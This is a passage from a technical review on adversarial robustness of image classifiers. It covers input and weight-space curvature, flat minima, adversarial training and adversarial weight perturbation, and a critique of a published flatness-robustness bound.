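Rescaling the logits inside ordinary PGD is an even simpler check. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) applied it with a factor of 10 to a defence that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. The reported robust accuracy fell by about 11%.

An attack with no effective limit on the perturbation should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image entirely. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for ballots, an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255 left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy. The other iterative attacks on cross-entropy also failed to reduce accuracy to zero. This check takes very little compute, but passing it is weak evidence that an attack is reliable, since an attack that works at 255/255 can still miss adversarial examples at 8/255.

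### Curvature of a different loss

The curvature also has to be measured on the loss that matters for classification. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, studied saliency maps, which score each pixel's influence on the prediction. An attacker can try to change the map without changing the predicted class. The explanation loss is the squared distance between the attacked image's map and the attacker's target map.

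To control the curvature of this loss, they added a term to PGD adversarial training,

λ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²,

where I is the saliency map and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalizes changes in the map, and a negative λ rewards them. The top 20 eigenvalues of the explanation loss's input Hessian fell with a positive λ and rose with a negative one. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD hardly moved. It was 35.11% without the extra term, 35.25% with the flatter explanation loss and 34.86% with the sharper one.

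Robust accuracy changed in some other settings, but not consistently with curvature. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the same architecture's robust accuracy rose from 73.98% to 86.81% with a positive λ and to 76.89% with a negative one. These figures are hard to trust because they are all more than 10 points above the corresponding clean accuracies of 62.85%, 69.88% and 62.75%, which means the attack was not finding the worst perturbations.

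The CIFAR-10 result is more surprising than it looks. The saliency map in that experiment multiplies each pixel by the derivative of the class score. For small noise, the change in the map is therefore roughly

x ⊙ Hζ + ζ ⊙ ∇f,

where f is the class score, H is its input Hessian and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A positive λ thus penalizes the curvature of the score itself, much as CURE penalizes that of the loss, but in random directions that mostly miss the large eigenvalues. It also came on top of adversarial training, which had presumably removed most of the curvature already. Chen and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the classification loss, so their experiment doesn't show that it is irrelevant to robustness. It does show that a flatter explanation loss is no evidence of a more robust classifier.

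### When input curvature is informative

Curvature is most informative about robustness when it is measured over the whole distance an attacker can use. In ImageNet experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, C measured at the clean images could not separate the adversarially trained network from the one trained with a gradient penalty. But the linearity error over random changes of up to 4/255 was lowest in the adversarially trained network, which was also the most robust. In both networks, this error was about 100 times lower than in the normal network. Qin and colleagues also report that networks trained with their linearity penalty are less prone to masking.

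Comparisons of C are also more useful between networks with similar gradients. Srinivas and colleagues show that for a step of length r, the loss changes by at most about r‖∇ℓ‖(1 + rC), so the effect of C depends on the gradient norm. Even when the gradient norms match, small differences in C are a poor guide to robustness. In their experiments, the CURE network had the same gradient norm as the gradient-penalty network and a higher C, but was slightly more robust at a budget of 0.2.

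For correctly classified images, using the difference between two logits removes the dependence on confidence, as long as the calculation also includes the margin and the slope. The curvature certificate includes both. Multiplying every logit by ten changes a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature limit of 10 to 10, 10 and 100, but the certified radius stays at 0.36. The robust accuracy that curvature is compared with should come from attacks that still work where the cross-entropy loss is flat, including at least one that uses logit differences and one that uses no gradients.

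## Does adversarial training find flat minima in the weights?

The answer depends on whether flatness is measured on the clean loss or the adversarial loss. Yao and colleagues found that a few epochs of adversarial training moved their networks to flatter regions, apparently of the clean loss. Two years later, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that larger perturbation budgets lead to sharper minima of the adversarial loss. Both groups used power iteration to compute the top 20 eigenvalues of the weight Hessian, so their results appear to conflict.

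### Flatter after a few epochs

Yao and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on clean images for 100 epochs, then added 5 epochs of adversarial training on MNIST or 10 on CIFAR-10. They repeated this with five attacks, including FGSM and two attacks that use the input Hessian. The adversarially trained networks had noticeably smaller eigenvalues than the original networks, both over the whole training set and over a random subset of 320 images. Yao and colleagues don't state which loss they differentiated. It was probably the clean loss, because they took the single images in the same MNIST experiment from the clean training data.

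The extra epochs changed the learning rate as well as the images. During the first 100 epochs, the rate halved every 5 epochs, ending about 500,000 times smaller than it started. The adversarial epochs began at the original rate of 0.01. A higher learning rate can move a network out of a sharp region even without adversarial examples, and no control network was trained for the same extra epochs on clean images.

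It is also unclear how robust these networks became. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the ten-step attack classified 63.88% of ten-step adversarial examples correctly, but those examples were made to fool the original network. Examples made to fool the newly trained network would be a harder test.

The objection about the learning rate applies less to a second experiment, which tracked the top eigenvalue throughout training, with and without adversarial examples. The eigenvalue stayed lower with adversarial examples. Yao and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a way to avoid the sharp minima that training with very large batches tends to reach. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy from 55.23% to 71.16% with batches of 50,000 images, but only from 75.59% to 76.12% with batches of 8,000. They call these results preliminary.

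### Sharper at larger budgets

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with budgets of up to 8/255. For each network, they computed the top 20 eigenvalues of the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, using the same budget as in training. The eigenvalues rose consistently with the budget, as they did in a small network on MNIST. The paper shows the eigenvalues only in plots.

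A larger budget could raise the eigenvalues by making the whole loss larger. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues divided the eigenvalues by the average adversarial loss at random weights, and the normalized eigenvalues still rose. This control is weak because the divisor is almost the same for every budget, so dividing by it can't remove differences that arise during training. On CIFAR-10, the average was 2.3034 with no attack and 2.3071 at 8/255, a difference of 0.16%. A network with random weights gives the ten classes roughly equal probabilities, so its loss is close to log 10 ≈ 2.3026 with or without an attack.

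One such difference is confidence. Liu and colleagues consider a linear classifier with two classes and weights of fixed length, on data that it classifies correctly even under attack. They prove that the weight curvature in every direction grows with the attack budget. In their formula, the budget affects the curvature only by lowering the classifier's confidence. Suppose an image has a margin of 5, which corresponds to a probability p of 0.993 for the correct class. If the attack cuts the margin to 3, p falls to 0.953, and the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature rises from 0.0066 to 0.045. The curvature from this image is then almost seven times as large at the same weights.

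The same effect probably contributes in deep networks. Normal training can fit the clean images almost perfectly, which drives this factor towards zero. Adversarial training usually can't fit the attacked images as well. For example, the adversarially trained ReLU network of Singla and colleagues got almost 18% of its attacked training images wrong at the end of training.

The size of the weights also affects the curvature. If a layer feeds into batch normalization, halving its weights leaves the classifier unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to them. Dividing by the loss at random weights does not correct for this.

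Adversarial training may not reach a minimum at all. The gradient with respect to the weights was almost zero at the end of normal training, but not at the end of adversarial training, where it was larger for larger budgets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights of adversarially trained networks are still fluctuating when training stops.

### Do the two results contradict each other?

| | Yao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
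| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss differentiated | Probably clean | Adversarial |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 10 epochs after 100 normal ones | 200 epochs from the start |
| Network on CIFAR-10 | Small, without batch normalization | ResNet-18 |
| Budget on CIFAR-10 | 0.02 per pixel value, about 5 grey levels | Up to 8 grey levels |
| Comparison | Same network before the extra epochs | Networks trained with other budgets |
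| Top eigenvalues | Fell | Rose with the budget |

These results are compatible, because adversarial training could make the clean loss flatter while the adversarial loss at the same weights remains sharp. But the different losses may not fully explain the results, because the networks, the length of training and the comparison differ too. A direct test would compute the weight Hessians of both losses at regular intervals during a single training run.

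### What happens when the attack changes abruptly

Liu and colleagues trace the sharpness to the maximum inside the adversarial loss. A small change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient with respect to the weights then jumps. They express this as a bound. If the clean loss is smooth, the gradients of the adversarial loss at two settings of the weights satisfy

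‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

L_θθ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast it changes with the image. The first term goes to zero as the two weight settings approach each other, but the second does not. The second term's factor of 2ε is the greatest distance between two perturbed versions of the same image.

Their illustration has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker may move x by up to ε. For positive θ the worst choice is 1 + ε, and for negative θ it is 1 − ε, so the adversarial loss is

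log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

The slope of the loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0. For ε = 0.6, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and training can still lower the loss by making θ negative. For ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so θ = 0 is now the minimum, and it is sharp. The classifier ignores its input at θ = 0. Liu and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with more classes also end up there if the budget is large enough.

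They tested the explanation on trained networks by moving the weights a short way in two opposite directions and attacking the same images at both points. Along random directions, the two perturbations were very similar and robust accuracy did not change. Along the top eigenvector of the weight Hessian, the perturbations differed much more and the robust error rose steeply. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish what causes what. Moving the weights along the sharpest direction changes the classifier a lot, which would change the worst perturbations even if they had nothing to do with the sharpness.

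If large budgets make training difficult, starting with a small one should help. Raising the budget linearly from zero lowered a ResNet-18's robust error on CIFAR-10 from 57.26% to 55.69% under a strong version of PGD. The lower error shows that the network trained better, but not that it reached a flatter minimum.

Liu and colleagues also found it harder to join two trained networks by a path of low adversarial loss when the budget was large, because stretches of higher loss appeared along the path as the budget grew. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a low-loss path between two adversarially trained VGG networks. Both groups trained the path to lower the adversarial loss. Their results may differ because of the networks they used or how they trained the paths.

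### How a small input gradient can sharpen the loss in the weights

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derive the extra curvature more explicitly. They assume that the loss is linear in the image within the budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the adversarial loss at an image is then

ℓ + ε‖g‖,

where g is the input gradient. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to the weights, with one row per pixel value and one column per weight. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives

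∇²(ℓ + ε‖g‖) = ∇²ℓ + (ε/‖g‖) AᵀA + remaining terms.

The middle term has no negative eigenvalues, because vᵀAᵀAv = ‖Av‖² ≥ 0 for any direction v in weight space. Xu and Zhang therefore expect the adversarial loss to have higher curvature in the weights than the clean loss, and they expect the difference to grow as the input gradient shrinks.

A toy example shows where the 1/‖g‖ comes from. Suppose the input gradient g has only two entries, the weights a and b. The penalty ε‖g‖ is then ε√(a² + b²), a cone with its tip at zero. At b = 0, its curvature in the direction of b is ε/a. Reducing a from 1 to 0.01 makes the input gradient 100 times smaller and this curvature 100 times larger. Training lowers the penalty by moving the weights towards the tip, which increases the curvature.

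Input curvature can therefore be low while weight curvature rises. The derivation assumes that the loss has no input curvature within the budget, but the additional weight curvature still appears. This additional curvature depends on how the input gradient changes when the weights change, which the input Hessian does not describe.

The argument is weaker as a proof that fitting attacked images requires a sharp minimum. Xu and Zhang treat the remaining terms as negligible, but one of them subtracts the part of AᵀA that comes from changes in the length of g. Together, the two terms are

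(ε/‖g‖) Aᵀ(I − uuᵀ)A, where u = g/‖g‖.

In the toy example, the cone is straight in the direction of a, although AᵀA alone would give it a curvature of ε/a there too. The subtraction matters most in the case Xu and Zhang focus on. They argue that once the network fits an image well, changing the weights mainly changes g along the input gradient of the logit. For a classifier with a single logit, g points along that gradient, so the subtraction removes exactly the part they expect to grow. With more classes, the subtraction removes only some of that part.

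The term doesn't always grow when g shrinks, either. If the logits become half as sensitive to the pixels and the derivatives in A also halve, AᵀA falls to a quarter of its size and the whole term halves. A smaller input gradient raises the weight curvature only if A shrinks more slowly than the square root of ‖g‖.

For budgets that limit the change to each pixel, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. This penalty is piecewise linear in g, so the extra term is zero unless some entry of g is exactly zero. When an entry changes sign, the attack on that pixel flips between +ε and −ε, and the weight gradient jumps. The abrupt changes that Liu and colleagues describe then replace the smooth curvature of Xu and Zhang.

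In *Relationship between Nonsmoothness in Adversarial Training, Constraints of Attacks, and Flatness in the Input Space*, Kanai and colleagues (2023) find that limiting an attack's change to each pixel can make the adversarial loss less smooth in the weights than limiting the attack's Euclidean length does. They also find that the flatter the loss is in the input space, the less smooth the adversarial loss tends to be in the weights. With the Euclidean limit, this happens because the attack follows the direction g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. When g is short, a small change in the weights can turn that direction a long way. Kanai and colleagues report that smoothing the adversarial loss with EntropySGD, an optimizer that favours wide valleys, improves adversarial training.

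### Weight curvature over a full training run

Xu and Zhang also measured the weight Hessian after every epoch. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

The top eigenvalues stayed small until the first cut in the learning rate. They rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150 and kept rising after the second cut, while robust test accuracy fell. In a network trained on clean images, the eigenvalues of the clean loss also rose after the first cut but dropped almost to zero after the second.

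The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Gradient descent with learning rate η and momentum κ is stable along an eigenvector only if its eigenvalue is below

2(1 + κ)/η.

With the momentum of 0.9 used here, the sharpness limit is 38 at first, 380 after the first learning-rate cut and 3,800 after the second. A high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions, and each cut lets it enter sharper ones. But normal training used the same schedule and ended with a nearly flat clean loss, so adversarial training must also contribute to the sharpness, even if only because the network never becomes as confident on attacked images as on clean ones.

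These measurements can't confirm the proposed mechanism. Xu and Zhang kept the adversarial examples fixed while differentiating with respect to the weights, a common approximation for which they cite Liu and colleagues. The extra term arises because the worst perturbation changes with the weights, so keeping the perturbation fixed leaves the term out. The fourfold rise must therefore have another cause.

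Shrinking weights could be one explanation for the larger eigenvalues. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128, decay alone would reduce the weights to about 38% of their size between epochs 100 and 150. The gradient steps offset some of this, but halving the weights that feed into batch normalization would be enough to quadruple the eigenvalues for those layers without changing the classifier.

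Li and Spratling found that input curvature also rises during robust overfitting, so input and weight curvature can grow together late in a run. But input curvature still stays far below that of a normally trained network. Weight curvature is higher under adversarial training than under normal training, at least when each network's own training loss is used. Xu and Zhang report that the top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian are much higher, especially at low learning rates.

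### Does weight curvature explain robust overfitting?

Xu and Zhang think that adversarial training finds flat minima in the weights. They argue from a bound on the adversarial loss for new images, which covers the weight settings among which training fluctuates. One term of the bound is half the sum of λᵢσᵢ², where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the weight Hessian and σᵢ² is the variance of the weights along its eigenvector. The same variance therefore raises the bound more in directions where the loss is sharper.

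In their account, cutting the learning rate first shrinks the fluctuations, and robust test accuracy jumps. The eigenvalues then keep growing, this term rises again, and test accuracy declines. The timing fits the curves they measured.

Their own formula gives the eigenvalues a smaller part in this than the account suggests. Once the fluctuations have settled,

λσ² = γ · (η/(1 − κ)) / (2 − ηλ/(1 + κ)),

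where γ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. A sharper direction also has smaller fluctuations, so λ nearly cancels unless it is close to the stability limit. At a learning rate of 0.01, raising λ from 10 to 40 increases λσ² by only 9%. Doubling the noise doubles it, and the noise did double between epochs 100 and 150. Growing gradient noise may therefore explain more of the rise than growing curvature.

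### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

Adversarial and normal training use different losses, which complicates comparing the flatness of their minima. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) compares adversarially trained networks with each other, using the adversarial loss for all of them.

Their main measure of flatness is the average rise in adversarial loss when random noise is added to the weights:

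average over ν of [ max over allowed δ of L(w + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y).

The noise ν in each layer can be at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Shrinking the weights also shrinks the noise, which removes the problem with batch normalization. A second version uses the worst ν instead of averaging over ν. Both versions recompute the adversarial examples after changing the weights, so they include the effect of a changing attack, which a Hessian computed with fixed adversarial examples does not.

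By this measure, flatter networks had lower adversarial loss on new images. Flatness decreased during robust overfitting, so early stopping selects a flatter network. Variants of adversarial training that improved robustness also tended to produce flatter networks, as did weight decay, label noise and stronger data augmentation. This is a correlation across methods that change much else about training, so flatness could be a sign of good generalization rather than its cause.

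Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, comes closer to an experiment because it acts on flatness directly. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). It attacks the weights as well as the images:

1. Perturb the images in the batch with PGD.
2. Move the weights w by a small v that raises the loss on these images, with the size of v in each layer limited to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights.
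3. Compute the gradient at w + v, then apply the update to the original weights w.

Near a minimum, where the weight gradient is close to zero, the worst step of length ρ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian. AWP therefore penalizes weight curvature much as adversarial training penalizes input curvature.

Xu and Zhang ran AWP with a limit of 0.01 and otherwise the same training settings. AWP reduced the growth of the eigenvalues and the gradient noise late in training, and they attribute its better robust generalization to the smaller noise-and-curvature term. The training loss on attacked images also stayed higher than with ordinary adversarial training, so some of the benefit could come from fitting the training images less closely, which would reduce overfitting even without a flatter minimum. Xu and Zhang suspect that AWP penalizes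 curvature too much, including in directions the network needs for robust features, and propose penalizing it more selectively.

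## Do flat minima in the weights make a network robust to input changes?

Adversarial weight perturbation improves robust generalization, but it perturbs the images as well as the weights, so it doesn't show whether flatness alone would help a normally trained network. Some benefit is plausible because the first layer multiplies the image by its weights, so a small change to the image can have the same effect as a small change to those weights.

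### An attack rewritten as a change in the weights

Suppose the first layer is fully connected, with a matrix W that has one row per unit and one column per pixel value. Its outputs before the activation are a = Wx. If an attacker adds r to the image, they become

W(x + r) = (W + E)x, where E = W r xᵀ / ‖x‖².

For this image, changing the weights by E has exactly the same effect as the attack. The size of E is at most ‖W‖‖r‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixels between 0 and 1, ‖x‖ is about 30, and if the attack changes every value by 8/255, ‖r‖ is 1.74. If ‖W‖ = 2, a weight change of size 0.12 or less has the same effect as the attack.

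The same structure links the two Hessians. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of one image's loss with respect to a. Since a is linear in x when W is fixed, and linear in W when x is fixed, the chain rule gives

weight Hessian of the first layer = A ⊗ xxᵀ, and input Hessian = WᵀAW.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole matrix xxᵀ. The eigenvalues of the product are the eigenvalues of A times those of xxᵀ, so the top weight eigenvalue is λ_W = λ_max(A)‖x‖². For a unit vector u in pixel space, uᵀWᵀAWu is at most λ_max(A)‖Wu‖². The top input eigenvalue λ_x therefore satisfies

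λ_x ≤ (‖W‖² / ‖x‖²) · λ_W.

With ‖W‖ = 2, ‖x‖ = 30 and a weight eigenvalue of 100, the input eigenvalue can't exceed 0.44. Almost everywhere in a ReLU network, A has no negative eigenvalues, so this also limits the size of the input Hessian. The bound doesn't cover kinks, however, and low input curvature doesn't imply low weight curvature. Weight curvature can still be high if changing the input can't move Wx in the direction in which A has the most curvature.

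The least-squares example of Yao and colleagues fits this bound exactly. Its weight curvature was 0.02 and its input curvature was 200, a ratio of 10,000, which equals θ²/x² for θ = 10 and x = 0.1. The loss can be flat in the weights and steeply curved in the input if the weights are large compared with the image.

The exact link doesn't hold for convolutional layers, because they apply the same few weights at every position. On a uniform image, for example, two positions can contribute equal and opposite amounts to the gradient of a shared weight. That gradient is then zero, although the input gradient is not.

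### What the average over the data set hides

Flatness usually refers to the average loss over many images, which can be flat even when the loss on a few images is sharp. In a ReLU network, each image's Hessian with respect to the first-layer weights has no negative eigenvalues, so the curvatures don't cancel when averaged over n images. A single image's top eigenvalue can therefore be up to n times that of the average Hessian. If the average Hessian over 50,000 training images has a top eigenvalue of 1, one image's Hessian could have a top eigenvalue of 50,000.

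The same problem arises at a finite distance when the attack is rewritten as a weight change E. E reproduces the attack's effect on one image, but it also changes the outputs for all the others. Flatness limits the average rise in loss over all images, and most of that rise could fall on the attacked image.

The training loss is averaged only over the training images, so its curvature in the weights can differ from the curvature of the loss on new images. In the CIFAR-10 network that Yao and colleagues trained with batches of 16, the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian was 0.64 on the training set and 32.78 on the test set.

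### The same classifier at a sharper minimum

If we multiply W by 10 and the next layer's weights by 1/10, the classifier and its input Hessian don't change, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. But A shrinks by a factor of 100, and the first layer's weight curvature shrinks with it. The factor ‖W‖² in the bound grows by a factor of 100, so the bound stays the same.

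Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to show that sharp minima can generalize too. Rescaling works better for sharpening a minimum than for flattening one. The next layer now receives inputs ten times as large, so its weight curvature rises by a factor of 100. If each layer's Hessian block had a trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) of 1 before rescaling, the traces become 0.01 and 100. Rescaling can therefore move a robust network to an arbitrarily sharp minimum, but it can't make the whole network arbitrarily flat.

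Flatness isn't necessary for robustness, but it may still be sufficient. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) makes the corresponding point about generalization and then derives what flatness guarantees.

### A limit on the slope

Ma and Ying consider a network f with a single output that fits all its training data exactly under the squared loss. With no errors left, the weight Hessian of the average loss depends only on first derivatives, and its trace T is the average squared length of the weight gradient of f. For the first layer, that gradient has length ‖∂f/∂a‖‖x‖, while the input gradient is Wᵀ∂f/∂a. Comparing the two gives

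average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) · T.

This limits the input gradient rather than the curvature, which makes it more relevant to robustness, since Srinivas and colleagues gained far more robustness from penalizing the input gradient than from lowering curvature alone. But the limit applies to the average over training images, so a few images can have much larger gradients.

To limit such outliers, Ma and Ying use the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch. A minimum where a few images have very large weight gradients is unstable, because batches containing those images throw the weights out of it. If the dynamics near the minimum are stable up to the k-th moment, with learning rate η and batch size B, then for every single weight

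average of (∂f/∂θⱼ)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ.

Larger values of k restrict outliers more, and when k is above 1, the limit is tighter for small batches. Ma and Ying use this limit to bound how much f can change near a training image, assuming that the weight gradient doesn't grow too much within the corresponding region of weight space.

How useful the limit is depends heavily on k. One of its factors is (2nw/B)^(1/2k) · √(2B/η). For n = 50,000 images, w = 1 million weights, a batch size of B = 20 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, this factor is about 1.4 million at k = 1 and about 61 at k = 10. Ordinary flatness corresponds to k = 1, so by itself it guarantees almost no robustness to input changes.

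Ma and Ying varied the learning rate or the batch size and found that networks with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients. They used a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The VGG result suggests that the relation can hold in convolutional networks, where the derivation doesn't apply directly. They plotted gradients but did not test the networks with adversarial attacks.

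They also address the rescaling problem. In the fully connected network, ‖W‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.27 during training and then levelled off. They argue that training keeps neighbouring ReLU layers balanced, so the first layer doesn't grow alone. But the balance is exact only in the limit of zero learning rate, and their theory predicts the strongest smoothing at high learning rates.

### Batch size, weight curvature and robustness

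The batch-size experiments of Yao and colleagues seem to support the idea that flat minima make a network robust. In their eight CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under FGSM tended to fall as weight curvature rose, but was unrelated to input curvature. As the batch size grew from 16 to 2,048, the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian on the training images rose from 0.64 to 80.18. Its rank correlation with accuracy on attacked test images is −0.93. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the eigenvalue also rose, from 0.022 to 1.09, as the batch size grew from 64 to 256, and accuracy under attack fell from 34.48% to 28.37%.

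Yao and colleagues argue that arbitrary rescaling is not a concern here because they changed only the training settings, not the model. But the training settings could also change the scale of the weights. The eight networks use batch normalization and were trained without weight decay, so each gradient step tends to enlarge the weights before a normalization layer. Training with small batches usually takes more steps, so it could produce larger weights, and hence lower weight curvature, without changing the classifier. This is only a possibility, because Yao and colleagues don't report weight norms.

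Even without that problem, the correlation would not show that flatness caused the robustness, because batch size affects both. The attack was also weak, as discussed earlier.

### A flatness measure that survives rescaling

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the rescaling between layers by using relative sharpness. They measure it in the last layer, which turns the features h into logits with a weight matrix V. For one image,

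κ = ‖V‖² · trace of the weight Hessian = ‖V‖² ‖h‖² Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k),

where ‖V‖² is here the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying V by 10 and dividing the features by 10 leaves κ unchanged.

They then apply the same substitution as before, this time to the features. If an attack changes h by some fraction Δ of its length, a change in V by at most the fraction Δ of its own size has the same effect. Let L be the largest factor by which the feature extractor can stretch a change in the image, and let r be the smallest length of the features. An image change of length δ then gives Δ ≤ Lδ/r. For a network with k classes and m features, at a minimum, they conclude that the loss rises by at most

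(L²δ²/2r²) · κ + (L⁶δ³/24r³) · km.

Lower relative sharpness should therefore mean a smaller rise in loss near the image. The second term doesn't depend on κ, so even perfect flatness gives only a limited safe radius. With L = 10, r = 1, ten classes, 512 features and δ = 0.1, this term exceeds 200,000. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

The paper's formula for the safe radius contains a separate error. When the first term of the bound dominates, setting the bound equal to a tolerated rise in loss gives a radius proportional to 1/√κ. The paper gives a cube root instead because its proof divides the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient.

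### The missing first-order term

In September 2026, Opazo raised a more basic objection in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term from the bound because the network is at a minimum, but training makes only the *average* gradient zero. Individual images still have nonzero gradients, which cancel out in the average. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, no finite weights make the gradient zero for even a single image.

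Opazo's counterexample has two classes and one feature, which is the input itself. The training set contains the input x = 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. At the best fit, the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The average gradient with respect to the weights is then zero, because the gradient from the example with label 0 is twice as large as the gradient from each example with label 1 and points in the opposite direction.

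For an example with label 1, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232. This is over 210 times the published bound of 0.000011. Almost all of the rise is the slope times the size of the step, 0.231 · 0.01 = 0.00231.

The repair puts the gradient back. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For every change d in the features,

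rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖².

The second term follows from the variance formula for the softmax, because a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. In the counterexample, the repaired bound exceeds the true rise by less than 0.1%. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, it guarantees a radius of 0.00043, while the published bound gives 0.0299, which is about 70 times too large.

The repaired bound has the same form as the theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with a gradient term and a curvature term, but holds at any distance. Turning it into a guarantee for images still requires dividing the radius by L, and the provable values of L for deep networks are usually very large.

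Opazo also tested whether the missing term matters in trained networks, using five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, which gives 10,240 model-image pairs. Each test moved the features along the gradient by a fraction of the features' length. The last two columns give medians.

| Fraction of feature length | Loss rose more than the κ term allows | Gradient term / κ term | Repaired bound / actual rise |
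| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.34% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The repaired bound held in every test, but it quickly becomes loose. For a tolerated rise of 0.1, the radius calculated from κ alone was too large for 24.43% of the pairs, which shows that the gradient matters in real networks. The small counterexample refutes the published bound, but these tests do not, because they leave out its cubic term, which could be large enough to cover the difference.

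Relative sharpness can also change without any change in the classifier's predictions. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes ‖V‖² and therefore κ. Opazo made the κ term 100 times larger this way, while the probabilities stayed the same up to rounding error. In ordinary trained ResNets the effect was small, at most about 12%, and subtracting the average weight vector from the weights of every class removes it.

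Opazo's paper is a single-author preprint, and Opazo discloses using generative AI tools, including to check derivations. Walter and colleagues presented theirs at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. This difference in status matters little for the missing term, because anyone can verify the counterexample with a calculator.

### Flat regions where the classifier is wrong

The critique undermines the positive half of Walter and colleagues' argument, but not their experiments, which mostly count against flatness as a sign of robustness. In the first experiment, they took a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, which scales the logits without changing the predicted classes. They then followed the path of a weak attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.025. Larger factors made the network flatter, and its loss hardly increased along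 the path until it suddenly rose sharply.

This flatness did not make the networks robust. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy rose from 0% for the original network to 93% for the one scaled by a factor of 100. But every adversarial example made on the original network also fooled the scaled ones. As in the earlier logistic example, larger logits had masked the gradients. Walter and colleagues used PGD's failure as indirect evidence of low input curvature because they thought the input Hessian would take too much computation. Power iteration would have given the Hessian's top eigenvalue with little computation.

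They also compared images within the same network. Images with lower relative sharpness could be perturbed further before the loss rose sharply, though the relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. This comparison is more informative because all the images share the same weights. But the relation may only reflect that images the network classifies confidently tend to lie further from the decision boundary.

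The comparison with adversarial training is the clearest evidence against using flatness to rank networks by robustness. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the loss stayed low over distances about 20 times as large as in a normally trained one. Yet the trace of its last layer's Hessian was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

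They then measured relative sharpness at each step of a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. It rose until the prediction changed, then dropped almost to zero as the attack continued. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the Uncanny Valley. The same rise and fall appeared in earlier layers of a WideResNet.

With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, explains the ridge.

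| p | Loss | Slope (absolute value) | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The curvature is the same for a confident correct answer and an equally confident wrong one, but the slope is 99 times larger for the wrong one. The loss surface beyond the ridge is therefore straight but sloped. The loss for the correct class keeps rising there at almost its full rate. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in this region, which is true only of the loss for the class the network predicts. A measure that uses only second derivatives can't distinguish confident correct answers from confident wrong ones, and a bound without a gradient term fails for the same reason.

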